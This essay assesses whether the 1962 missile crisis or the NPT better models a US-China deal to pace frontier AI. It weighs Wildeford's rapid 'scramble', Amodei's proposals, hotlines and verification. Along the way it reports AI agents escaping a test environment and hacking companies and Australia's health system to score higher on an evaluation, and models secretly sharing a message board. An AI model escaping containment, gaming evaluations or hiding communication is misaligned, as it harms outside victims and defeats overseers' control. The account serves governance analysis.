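# The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for an agreement to slow AI

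## The two Cold War cases and the AI agreements they are compared with

People who want governments to slow the development of artificial intelligence often look to two Cold War cases as models. Two leaders settled the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 in under two weeks. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took years to negotiate and relies on inspectors. An agreement on AI might come about as the 1962 settlement did, with a fright forcing a handful of leaders to strike a bargain at once, using whatever intelligence reports they have. It might instead follow the NPT, with diplomats writing down obligations and an international agency checking that states keep them.

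### The crisis and the treaty

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser told him that reconnaissance photographs showed the Soviet Union installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *JFK Learns That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba*. The Soviet Union had repeatedly denied doing so. Six days later, Kennedy made the discovery public and announced a naval "quarantine" of the island, according to the Council's *President John F. Kennedy Tells the World*. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, he made the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, one public offer and one secret offer, according to the Council's *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity*. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles the next day. Under the bargain, in which Cuba's government had no part, the United States publicly pledged not to invade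 Cuba and privately promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. McNamara (2024) estimates in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that it took about 25 years to get from the first nuclear weapons to a working global framework. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise to work towards disarmament, and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the other parties' nuclear material. Nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty has outlived many agreements between Washington and Moscow, but its members are divided.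 Their 2026 review conference closed without consensus on an outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). New START, which had limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Who wants to slow AI, and by how much

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence or in training at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, adopts a definition based on danger instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines frontier models as highly capable ones that could pose a severe risk to public safety. An agreement that limits the most advanced models would need constant revision, while one that limits dangerous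 capabilities would require the parties to agree on what is dangerous.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress accelerates. A pacing agreement limits how fast frontier capabilities grow, and a pause temporarily sets that limit to zero.

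In 2026 the loudest calls to pace AI development came from inside the industry. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, said the company had paused its model training because of the breach. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against the new capabilities.

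A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison noted 1,324 signatures when he wrote about it, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The count later reached 1,386. The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed for pacing, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a comment attached to the letter, one signatory warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make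 things worse.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown him a swarm of agents fanatically pursuing goals nobody had set. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Earlier proposals for a pause, from 2023 on, had made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

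Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the third step would be an agreement between rivals like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev reached, and Amodei hedges it most, with the words "to the extent this is possible".

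*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and bring outside evaluators into the company. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the fifth principle was pacing the frontier itself. Amodei rejected stronger measures, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on AI.

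In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, went much further than pacing and called for an outright ban on superintelligence. He argued that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. A ban is simpler than a speed limit because it names a thing that nobody may build, and in that respect it is closer to the NPT's rule for states without nuclear weapons. But the NPT let five states keep the weapons they had already built, while a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leaders in AI too.

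Others doubt the people calling for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The two governments that matter most were even less receptive. President Donald Trump had indicated he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, reported within days of the essay. Singer thought Beijing's reaction had more to do with geopolitics than with any permanent position, and might change as Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

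### Four uses of the comparison

Commentators in this debate cite the Cold War to support at least four different claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

Some expect the next serious negotiation over AI to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than the negotiation of the NPT. They think governments will put off hard choices until an event scares them. Leaders will then have only days to negotiate, so a few of them will bargain directly and rely on their own intelligence services to check whether the other side complies. This forecast doesn't address whether the talks would succeed, and it depends heavily on how much warning leaders get.

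In The Age's *Trump and Xi alone may have the chance to stop AI*, the newspaper columnist James Titcomb treats the two cases as a sequence. He writes that the missile crisis brought the world to the edge of nuclear war, that governments then worked together to pull it back, and that the NPT was the great success of that effort. People who worry about superintelligence now want something similar. The history partly supports this reading. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* lists what followed the crisis: a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, both in 1963, and later the talks that produced limits on strategic arms. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) also traces the test ban and the NPT to cooperation that the crisis made possible, but it starts the story of the test ban earlier.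 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing in 1954, and states without nuclear weapons rallied behind the idea through the 1950s while the nuclear powers showed little enthusiasm. The crisis therefore changed the superpowers' minds about a proposal that others had already worked out. Nearly six years passed between the crisis and the signing of the NPT, which is a long time by the standards of AI.

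The argument for a hotline depends much less on history. Siobhan Kennedy wrote *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) for Channel 4 News on 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. Australia had just disclosed that OpenAI agents had hacked into its healthcare system in June. OpenAI did not discover the breach until August and told the Australian government in September. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked Kennedy what would happen if the next such agent were American and the target Chinese, or the reverse. The targeted country would have to decide whether the breach was an accident or an attack, and the other government would need a way to persuade it that nobody had ordered the breach. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing raised the same worry.

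Officials have taken up the idea. In his November essay, Amodei applauds White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Pearl (2026), in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI 'Crisis Hotlines' With China*, reported that on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, told a conference in Qatar that rivals who disagree on much else "can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation". A hotline is a good remedy for misunderstanding, but it does not limit research, so two governments could use one faithfully while racing to develop AI as fast as before.

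The Cuban Missile Crisis also serves as a model for a crisis caused by AI. In this scenario, a laboratory in China reaches recursive self-improvement, and its systems start to gain strategically decisive abilities within days or even hours. Other governments might see this as a loss they could never reverse, and if nobody had agreed in advance how to halt such work, threats and force might be their only quick responses. Such a crisis could be harder to defuse than the one in Cuba. American aircraft could photograph the missile sites and watch the missiles leave, but outsiders would find it difficult to confirm that a laboratory had kept a promise to stop a training run. The point about verification is strong at any speed, but the timescale is more speculative. When Amodei described the acceleration already under way in September, he was thinking in months. A slower breakthrough would leave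 more time for talks, but perhaps also for rivals to prepare an attack.

### What a historical analogy can establish

Hatz has surveyed the literature on whether any of these arguments can rely on nuclear history. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works, after excluding those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing agreements or law cover particular uses of AI.

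She sorts them into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists such as Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret and governments debated international control of the atom. Others deal with strategy between rival powers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage the AI infrastructure it would need. A third group designs international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the IAEA, with advanced chips taking the place of uranium. The last group covers domestic regulation and borrows rules from nuclear power, such as requiring operators to show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

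Hatz's account of these areas does not include the Cuban Missile Crisis. The scholars she reviews write about treaties, agencies, deterrence and arms races. Comparisons with the crisis come mostly from journalists and commentators, so they have received less scrutiny.

Her main finding is that an analogy can be useful where the two cases differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. It also makes bold proposals respectable by showing that serious people once made them. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, governments discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. It gives warnings too, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American version of that scheme, as an attempt to cement US nuclear dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of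 the works in the review, conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That lesson holds even if AI does not resemble a bomb, and it applies uncomfortably well to Amodei's September essay, where he promises that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

Such reasoning can prove only a limited amount, and Hatz cites Toby Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals, as well as a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about generalising from a single case. The missile crisis shows that hostile powers can settle a grave dispute quickly, but not how likely they are to do so, since nobody knows how often the same thirteen days would have ended in war. Hatz's own sample is also biased, because she looked for works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Her review can therefore show how people use the comparison, but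 not whether they would have learned more from aviation or finance.

The critics whom Hatz cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has applications across the whole economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, that experts disagree about its dangers and that it changes fast. Most scholars in her review accept some of these objections and decline to call the AI competition as a whole an arms race. McNamara, who sees some value in nuclear parallels, concedes that many AI techniques are easy to replicate once someone has paid for the innovation, so a treaty that relied on stigma alone would come under serious pressure. He suggests reinforcing it with licensing and chip tracking.

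The objection nearly rules out a treaty on AI in general, which would have to cover hospital software and translation tools. It is weaker against the 2026 proposals, which target only the few developers at the frontier and the automation of their research. It still applies to them, because a model that could run a cyberattack may also help find a drug, and every month of delay postpones such benefits, a loss that removing the missiles from Cuba did not involve.

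## What would bring leaders to negotiate, and how much time they would have

Peter Wildeford, who works on American chip export policy, thinks an AI agreement would begin much as the missile crisis did. In his post *The Scramble* (Wildeford, 2026), he imagines a president who is extremely worried about superintelligence. The president summons the heads of the AI companies and his national security advisers to the White House and asks whether the companies can slow down before they reach dangerous capabilities. Some reply that they have no good plan for slowing down, since a competitor might undercut them. The president also asks whether China would slow down too or use a deal to catch up in secret. The meeting is chaotic, but he still has to make a decision.

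### Wildeford's forecast

Wildeford thinks treaties are too slow for this situation. Negotiators want exact definitions and need hundreds of technical experts. By his count, the NPT took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. He expects an alarmed president to act with whatever the government already has. A small group would make the decisions, knowing little about the other side's intentions, while rival factions in the bureaucracy tried to sway them. Some of their first decisions would be hard to undo.

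Wildeford calls the opening period the scramble. He gives it roughly two to four weeks, during which the US government commits itself to strong action and gets a first deal done. This interim deal should provide about three months. It would rely mainly on the president's executive powers, and it might put strict requirements on data centres above a certain size to delay the training of any model capable of recursive self-improvement. Governments would check compliance with satellites, spies and inspections, because they already trust those methods. Meanwhile, they would work on a durable deal that brings in other countries and perhaps Congress. Wildeford expects this second deal to look much more like a treaty, so his comparison with 1962 covers only the first few months. Safe superintelligence would come last, if people want it and have learned how to build it.

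He proposes a crash programme for verification technology to get from the interim deal to the durable one. Its model is Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. The US federal government spent about $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief, and a tiny fraction of that would far exceed all spending to date on verifying AI agreements.

This plan delays pacing and lets companies carry on, provided they stop short of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Wildeford sees no political will for a pause now, and he is glad that nobody paused between 2022 and 2025, because people learned a lot from the models of those years. But somebody would have to recognise when a delayed limit should take effect. He lists this among the questions a president would ask and does not answer it. An immediate stop would be cruder but would not depend on that judgement.

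The American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" and check one another's compliance. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could offer rewards or apply pressure. Wildeford thinks the United States could begin parts of the interim deal alone because it is ahead. He estimates that China is roughly six months behind the American frontier, and eight to ten months behind Anthropic's Mythos-class models after accounting for China's slower growth in compute. If American companies stopped, he guesses that Chinese companies would need 10 to 14 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, since they would no longer have new American work to learn from.

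On those figures, a three-month American pause would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead. Wildeford still says the United States should not go far without China. But his numbers suggest that the president most urgently needs a deal with a handful of American companies, and that talks with China could last longer than four weeks. The numbers could be wrong if China is hiding large data centres, which is one of the president's questions.

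Wildeford wrote the post mainly to change what people prepare. He estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and he would not be surprised if the number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold after the scramble. He does not explain how he reached the estimate. If it is roughly right, the few people available should postpone some work, such as cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model. He wants them to prepare things a government could use at once, including records of who holds which chips, satellite and heat monitoring of data centres, and procedures for inspectors. He also wants philanthropists to fund prizes for such tools and somebody to draft the president's briefing memo before the meeting.

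### How the 1962 crisis began

*A Nuclear Nightmare* (Reif, 2012) dates the start of the crisis to the day Kennedy learned of photographs that a U-2 spy plane had taken two days earlier. Soviet crews were already at work by then, so the discovery started the crisis.

For the next six days Kennedy's advisers met in secret as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Wildeford puts the group at roughly fifteen people. They considered an air strike, an air strike followed by an invasion, and a naval quarantine, according to JFK Library's *Duck and Cover* (2022). Kennedy told everyone to keep to their usual schedules to avoid suspicion. On the first morning he met with an astronaut and the man's children before joining the group.

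Those six days probably improved the decision. The group's first reactions included air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy later told his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, that his advisers doubted a strike would destroy all the missiles. Kennedy also expected the Soviet Union to answer an invasion by taking Berlin, which he thought would leave him no response except nuclear weapons. The quarantine let him wait and still invade later, and he told congressional leaders that he was moving forces into position to do so within seven days. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, says in NTI's *Risky Business* that the American success was ultimately about buying time. Kennedy got through the crisis partly by choosing an option he could revise, though Wildeford is right that early choices can be hard to reverse.

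Kennedy also nearly lost the time he had. By 21 October several newspapers had noticed troops moving towards the south-east, and he telephoned the publishers of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to ask them to hold back the story. A president facing an AI emergency might not get a week of secrecy, because the company's staff, its outside evaluators and the victims of an intrusion could all know about the problem first.

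The record supports Wildeford's claim that few people make the decisions. Kennedy waited until the day of his speech to brief twenty members of Congress, and the historian Fredrik Logevall says they understood they were there "to be informed rather than consulted". Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright wanted more aggressive action, but Kennedy went ahead with the quarantine. Allied leaders also got notice, as did Khrushchev, through the Soviet ambassador.

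Carrying out a decision involves many more people than making it. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) considers how organisational failures could have caused a nuclear war that neither leader intended, because people at many levels of both militaries could act on their own. Laurence Chang and Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive, quoted by Dickinson College, point to unauthorised military and covert actions, misread signals and serious intelligence failures. They doubt that anyone can "manage" a severe crisis. An order to halt AI development would raise a similar problem, since it would have to reach engineers in several companies and, in the worst case, software agents that have stopped following instructions.

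Wildeford's premise about poor information only partly fits Kennedy's case. Kennedy knew little about Soviet intentions but a great deal about the missiles. On 22 October his CIA director could tell Congress that the Soviets had 36 launchers at nine bases. A president worried about an AI breakthrough might have nothing as definite to count.

The photographs also alarmed Washington because Kennedy had already said he would not accept such missiles in Cuba. "You have warned these people time and again," Russell told him at the briefing. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, supported Kennedy but observed that many Europeans had lived near Soviet nuclear weapons for so long that they had got used to them. If the United States and China never say which AI developments they would refuse to tolerate, an intelligence report of such a development may lead to an argument about whether it matters.

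### What could play the part of the photographs

The Hugging Face break-in is one event that could bring leaders to negotiate. It began well before the public heard of it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) traces it to May, when agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. Their online activity grew in June, and outsiders didn't learn until August that the July attack was much worse than OpenAI had first implied. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models OpenAI was training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the company noticed this only after the attack.

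American politicians reacted quickly to the disclosure. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that by 23 July members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting advanced AI development. These were proposals for American law, and the disclosure did not set off the kind of emergency talks between governments that Wildeford describes.

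The AI agents that broke into Australia's healthcare system came close to private medical records. According to Siobhan Kennedy, this was the first time AI agents had hacked into a foreign government. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called Sam Altman to complain, and Altman admitted that the agents "took actions we did not intend". The news coincided with Xi Jinping's visit, which was a good time for a larger response, but Trump had already ruled out a truce, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". American and Chinese officials had discussed a notification system for AI safety, a version of the hotline idea.

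Neither incident gave leaders a deadline, as the Soviet missiles did in 1962. Those missiles were not yet ready to fire, so every day of delay made Kennedy's position worse. The public learned of the Australian intrusion about three months after it happened. An incident that is already over gives governments a reason to write rules, but they can do so at their usual speed. The delay is also a problem for Wildeford's interim deal, which is supposed to last only about as long. Detecting hidden training is different from detecting a runaway agent, but a government that relies on companies to report trouble could easily hear of it too late.

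The cryptography findings of December 2026 are closer to the photographs in one respect, because officials learned of them before the public did. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in current cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had already told the US government. The White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement, and eight technology companies issued another. Together they urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

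This was a real discovery with security consequences. Within days, the government and companies worked together to strengthen their defences, but they did not propose limits on the models that had found the weaknesses. The two companies also withheld their methods, for good reason, so a foreign leader would have to take the finding partly on trust. Mowshowitz says some such capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American firms lacked a large lead. A Chinese official might agree and conclude that China should catch up.

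An alarm can also be false. Biddle recounts a CNN report from September about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. In a scramble, leaders would have even less time to check such a report, and AI tools might have written much of what they were reading.

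### Whether an alarm would lead to a deal

The public is already worried about the pace of AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In 1962 the leaders became alarmed first, six days before voters knew anything. Voters may eventually push a president to act, but they cannot make him believe, as Kennedy privately did, that he has only days.

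Wildeford concedes that no scramble looks imminent. The refusals of 2026 do not refute his forecast, which is about what follows once a president is convinced. But they leave open whether any president will be convinced, and a deal needs a second leader who is. Khrushchev already knew there were missiles in Cuba, whereas a Chinese leader would have to be persuaded of the danger from AI. According to Siobhan Kennedy, the Chinese regard American executives' warnings of extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. They would view evidence from an American laboratory with the same suspicion.

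Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, doubts that a disaster will finally make Washington act. He argues in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) that the cyber debate has followed the same failed pattern for thirty years. Experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that politicians will act only afterward. The press then treats the experts' worry as evidence of the threat. This is a fair warning against planning everything around one expected shock, but a shock can still change a good deal, as the missile crisis did.

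Lawson was responding to news that AI companies were rehearsing for a catastrophe. On 9 October the Axios reporter Maria Curi wrote that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through such scenarios. They expected that within six to twelve months a large event, most likely a cyberattack, would cut off financial services, internet access or even power and water. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, likens the exercises to Pentagon war games.

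The companies were preparing for the political response to a catastrophe as well as the damage from it. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the executives thought no regulation could pass now but wanted to shape the rules leaders would adopt after the first catastrophe, so they were hurrying to educate members of Congress. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it treated none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

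These exercises are poor evidence about how a president and his advisers would behave, because the players are company executives dealing with an angry public at home. An exercise that tested Wildeford's forecast would give officials an ambiguous report about a foreign laboratory and record what they chose and how long they took. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, also draws on tabletop exercises, along with conversations with experts and experience at OpenAI. The exercises are background to the proposal, so they cannot show whether real officials would accept it.

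The company exercises show a difficulty with private ownership. Kennedy and Khrushchev were bargaining over their own governments' weapons, but an American president would have to bargain over systems that companies own, and rely on those companies to tell him what the systems can do. Wildeford's charter is meant to solve the ownership problem by letting companies check their rivals, which gives them less reason to fear being undercut. It does less to reduce the president's reliance on them for information. If the companies have rehearsed and the White House has not, the companies will probably bring the only finished draft to the meeting.

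A hurried agreement might also do harm. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparation but leaves open whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might carry it out badly. It calls for measures that target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and that have few downsides if the feared risks never appear. The measures should not put cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that a few companies could turn to their own advantage. If the largest developers write a charter in a fortnight, it could easily create such a regulator. Wildeford's defence is that the first deal needs to last only about three months. But a short deal is safer only if someone has settled in advance how it will end. Wildeford himself worries that the people who decide when to end it may be those who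 gain from resuming development, or from never resuming it.

### How much preparation a fast deal needs

The amount of warning matters more than anything else in these plans, and nobody knows how much there would be. If a system gained decisive abilities within hours, even a rushed two-week response would be too late. *Mikko's Shortform* finds little public sign that governments have prepared for such a sudden breakthrough. Classified plans may exist, but they cannot reassure or deter rivals who don't know about them. Several weeks of warning would make Wildeford's sequence possible, and a year could let diplomats settle much of the detail before anyone signed.

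Others put more weight on technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, and that such tools made nuclear cooperation possible. A paper by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), advises the United States to keep its options open because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain. It recommends that the government pay now for ways to verify possible agreements and for "break-glass" plans to use in a crisis.

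Wildeford agrees that a good scramble depends largely on what exists when it starts, but he would put different tools first, and he relies on a burst of money and talent during the interim deal to produce the rest. More money may not produce them that quickly. Operation Warp Speed, which he uses as his model, took about seven months to reach its first authorised vaccine and built on years of earlier research. Three months would be a short time to invent a verification system, let alone persuade Chinese and American officials to trust it. Kennedy could respond within days because the U-2 had been flying since the 1950s and the government already employed people who knew how to read its photographs.

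## How the 1962 settlement was struck, and what an AI deal would trade

The U-2 photographs let Kennedy choose when to act, but he still had to get the missiles out of Cuba. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would remove them, after six days of pressure and bargaining that began with Kennedy's televised speech on the 22nd.

### The quarantine and the two letters

Kennedy began with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. William Morgan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023) describes it as an intermediate step to press Khrushchev to stop installing missiles before Kennedy resorted to force. The general commanding Tactical Air Command had told Kennedy that even a large air strike would destroy only 90 to 95% of the missiles. A strike would also kill many Russians and leave no room for diplomacy.

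The quarantine worked on ships still at sea, and Khrushchev called home the vessels carrying his longer-range missiles, which could have flown about 4,000 kilometres. But the medium-range missiles were already in Cuba, and more of them became ready to fire every day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Kennedy told his advisers on the morning of 26 October that he could get them out only by invading or by trading something the Soviets wanted.

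Khrushchev's first letter reached the White House that evening, more than eleven hours after the US embassy in Moscow received it. He offered to send no more arms to Cuba if the United States declared that it would not invade or support an invasion. The need for Soviet "military specialists" on the island would then disappear, he wrote. This offer to remove the nuclear missiles was vague, but the Americans had heard a clearer version that day. Over lunch, the KGB's station chief in Washington, Alexander Fomin, had asked the ABC News reporter John Scali about a deal in which the Soviets would remove the missiles under United Nations inspection and Kennedy would publicly promise not to invade. Fomin was acting on his own initiative, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had coordinated the two approaches.

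A second letter arrived the next morning. Khrushchev now also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Morgan reports that scholars are now sure Khrushchev wrote both letters, though for years people thought he had written the first out of fear and tougher colleagues had written the second. Between the two letters, he had read a translation of a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann suggesting a swap of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. He decided he could get more, and he had Radio Moscow broadcast the new demand so that it would reach Washington quickly. The broadcast also made it harder for Kennedy to agree without appearing to give in.

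### The secret half of the bargain

Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to accept the first letter and ignore the second. Kennedy kept raising the Jupiters, which he knew were obsolete, and he thought the crisis would end sooner if Khrushchev had something he could present as a win. His formal reply on 27 October offered only the pledge not to invade. That evening he kept his brother Robert and seven other men behind after the main meeting, told them he would also withdraw the Jupiters within four or five months, and swore them to secrecy. Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and stressed that the president needed an answer within a day. Khrushchev and his colleagues accepted it the next morning.

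The secrecy mattered because removing the Jupiters would hurt the United States mainly in how it looked. Only fifteen were in Turkey, and officials had already discussed replacing them with a missile submarine. But Washington had sent such missiles to Europe after the Sputnik launches to convince its allies that it would defend them. If Kennedy had openly given them up to remove a threat to American cities, the allies could have concluded that he would trade away their protection. He also faced congressional elections in November and Republican critics who called his Cuba policy timid. In 1961 he had accepted advice that withdrawing the Jupiters "might seem a sign of weakness". A private promise gave Khrushchev the missiles' removal and spared Kennedy most of the political damage.

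That arrangement hurt Khrushchev, who could show the win to his colleagues in the Kremlin but not to the world. Those colleagues removed him two years later, and his adventurism in Cuba was among the charges. Several American officials lied about the trade for years, sometimes to Congress. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, quoted by Dickinson College, wonders whether the planners of the Vietnam War would have had less faith in carefully measured threats if they had known about the trade. People who cite 1962 as proof that firmness works on a rival may be making the same mistake, because the public story left out one of the two American concessions.

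### How a risk of war works as a threat

Kennedy's offer came with pressure, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard explanation of such pressure in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A leader can do things that make nuclear war more likely to start by accident, through a panicking officer or a misread signal. Both sides are then in danger, and either can end it by giving way. He can't easily threaten to start the war on purpose, because nobody believes he would choose to destroy his own country. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where the ground is slippery, until the other agrees to his terms.

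Suppose a leader expects the other side to give way if war doesn't come first. Holding out makes sense only while the probability of war is below *c/w*, where *c* is how bad backing down would be for him and *w* is how bad war would be. If war would be a thousand times worse than backing down, he should give in once the risk passes one in a thousand. The side that minds backing down more therefore has an advantage, as does a side that underestimates the danger.

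Khrushchev compared his policy to a glass filled until the water bulges above the rim without spilling, as Morgan recounts. By 26 October he was less confident. In a letter that day, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he told Kennedy that they were pulling on a rope with a knot of war in it, and that if they kept pulling, neither of them might be able to untie it.

In Schelling's account, the possibility of an accident gives the threat its force. A government cannot make brinkmanship safe by improving its procedures, because a confrontation that both sides knew to be safe would put no pressure on either.

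### What the early accounts left out

The first histories of the crisis came from Kennedy's circle. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and his assistant Arthur Schlesinger published admiring books in 1965, and Robert Kennedy drafted *Thirteen Days* to help his campaign for president. They described a calm president who forced the Soviets to back down. Then the White House tapes became public, Soviet archives partly opened, and American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis met at conferences. Morgan says historians now see the crisis as a dangerous draw, reached after miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. This supports Chang and Kornbluh's doubts about crisis management.

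Several of the worst moments came on 27 October. A U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight strayed into Soviet airspace. Over Cuba, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden this, but the crew expected an invasion, and a deputy commander gave permission while his superior was out. Kennedy had said he would attack any site that shot down a U-2. He decided not to, although neither he nor his advisers could explain why the Soviets would destroy an aircraft while offering a deal.

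American warships were dropping small explosive charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but there is no evidence that it reached the submarine captains. When the submarine B-59 surfaced with flat batteries and foul air, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought he was under attack and shouted that he would fire his nuclear torpedo. A signals officer happened to be blocking the ladder, which gave a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, time to calm him. Morgan thinks B-59 was not quite as close to firing as earlier writers believed.

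He considers an invasion the greater danger. Kennedy had told his forces to be ready to invade on 29 or 30 October. The Americans did not learn until a 1992 conference in Havana that the Soviets had brought 104 warheads for short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba. Some were for cruise missiles aimed at the American base at Guantánamo, and a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched one. The Soviet commanders who had shot down a U-2 against orders would have been under far more stress during a landing.

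These events frightened Khrushchev into closing the deal. A message from Castro, urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba, also alarmed him. The brinkmanship worked much as Schelling described, but the same events could have started a war.

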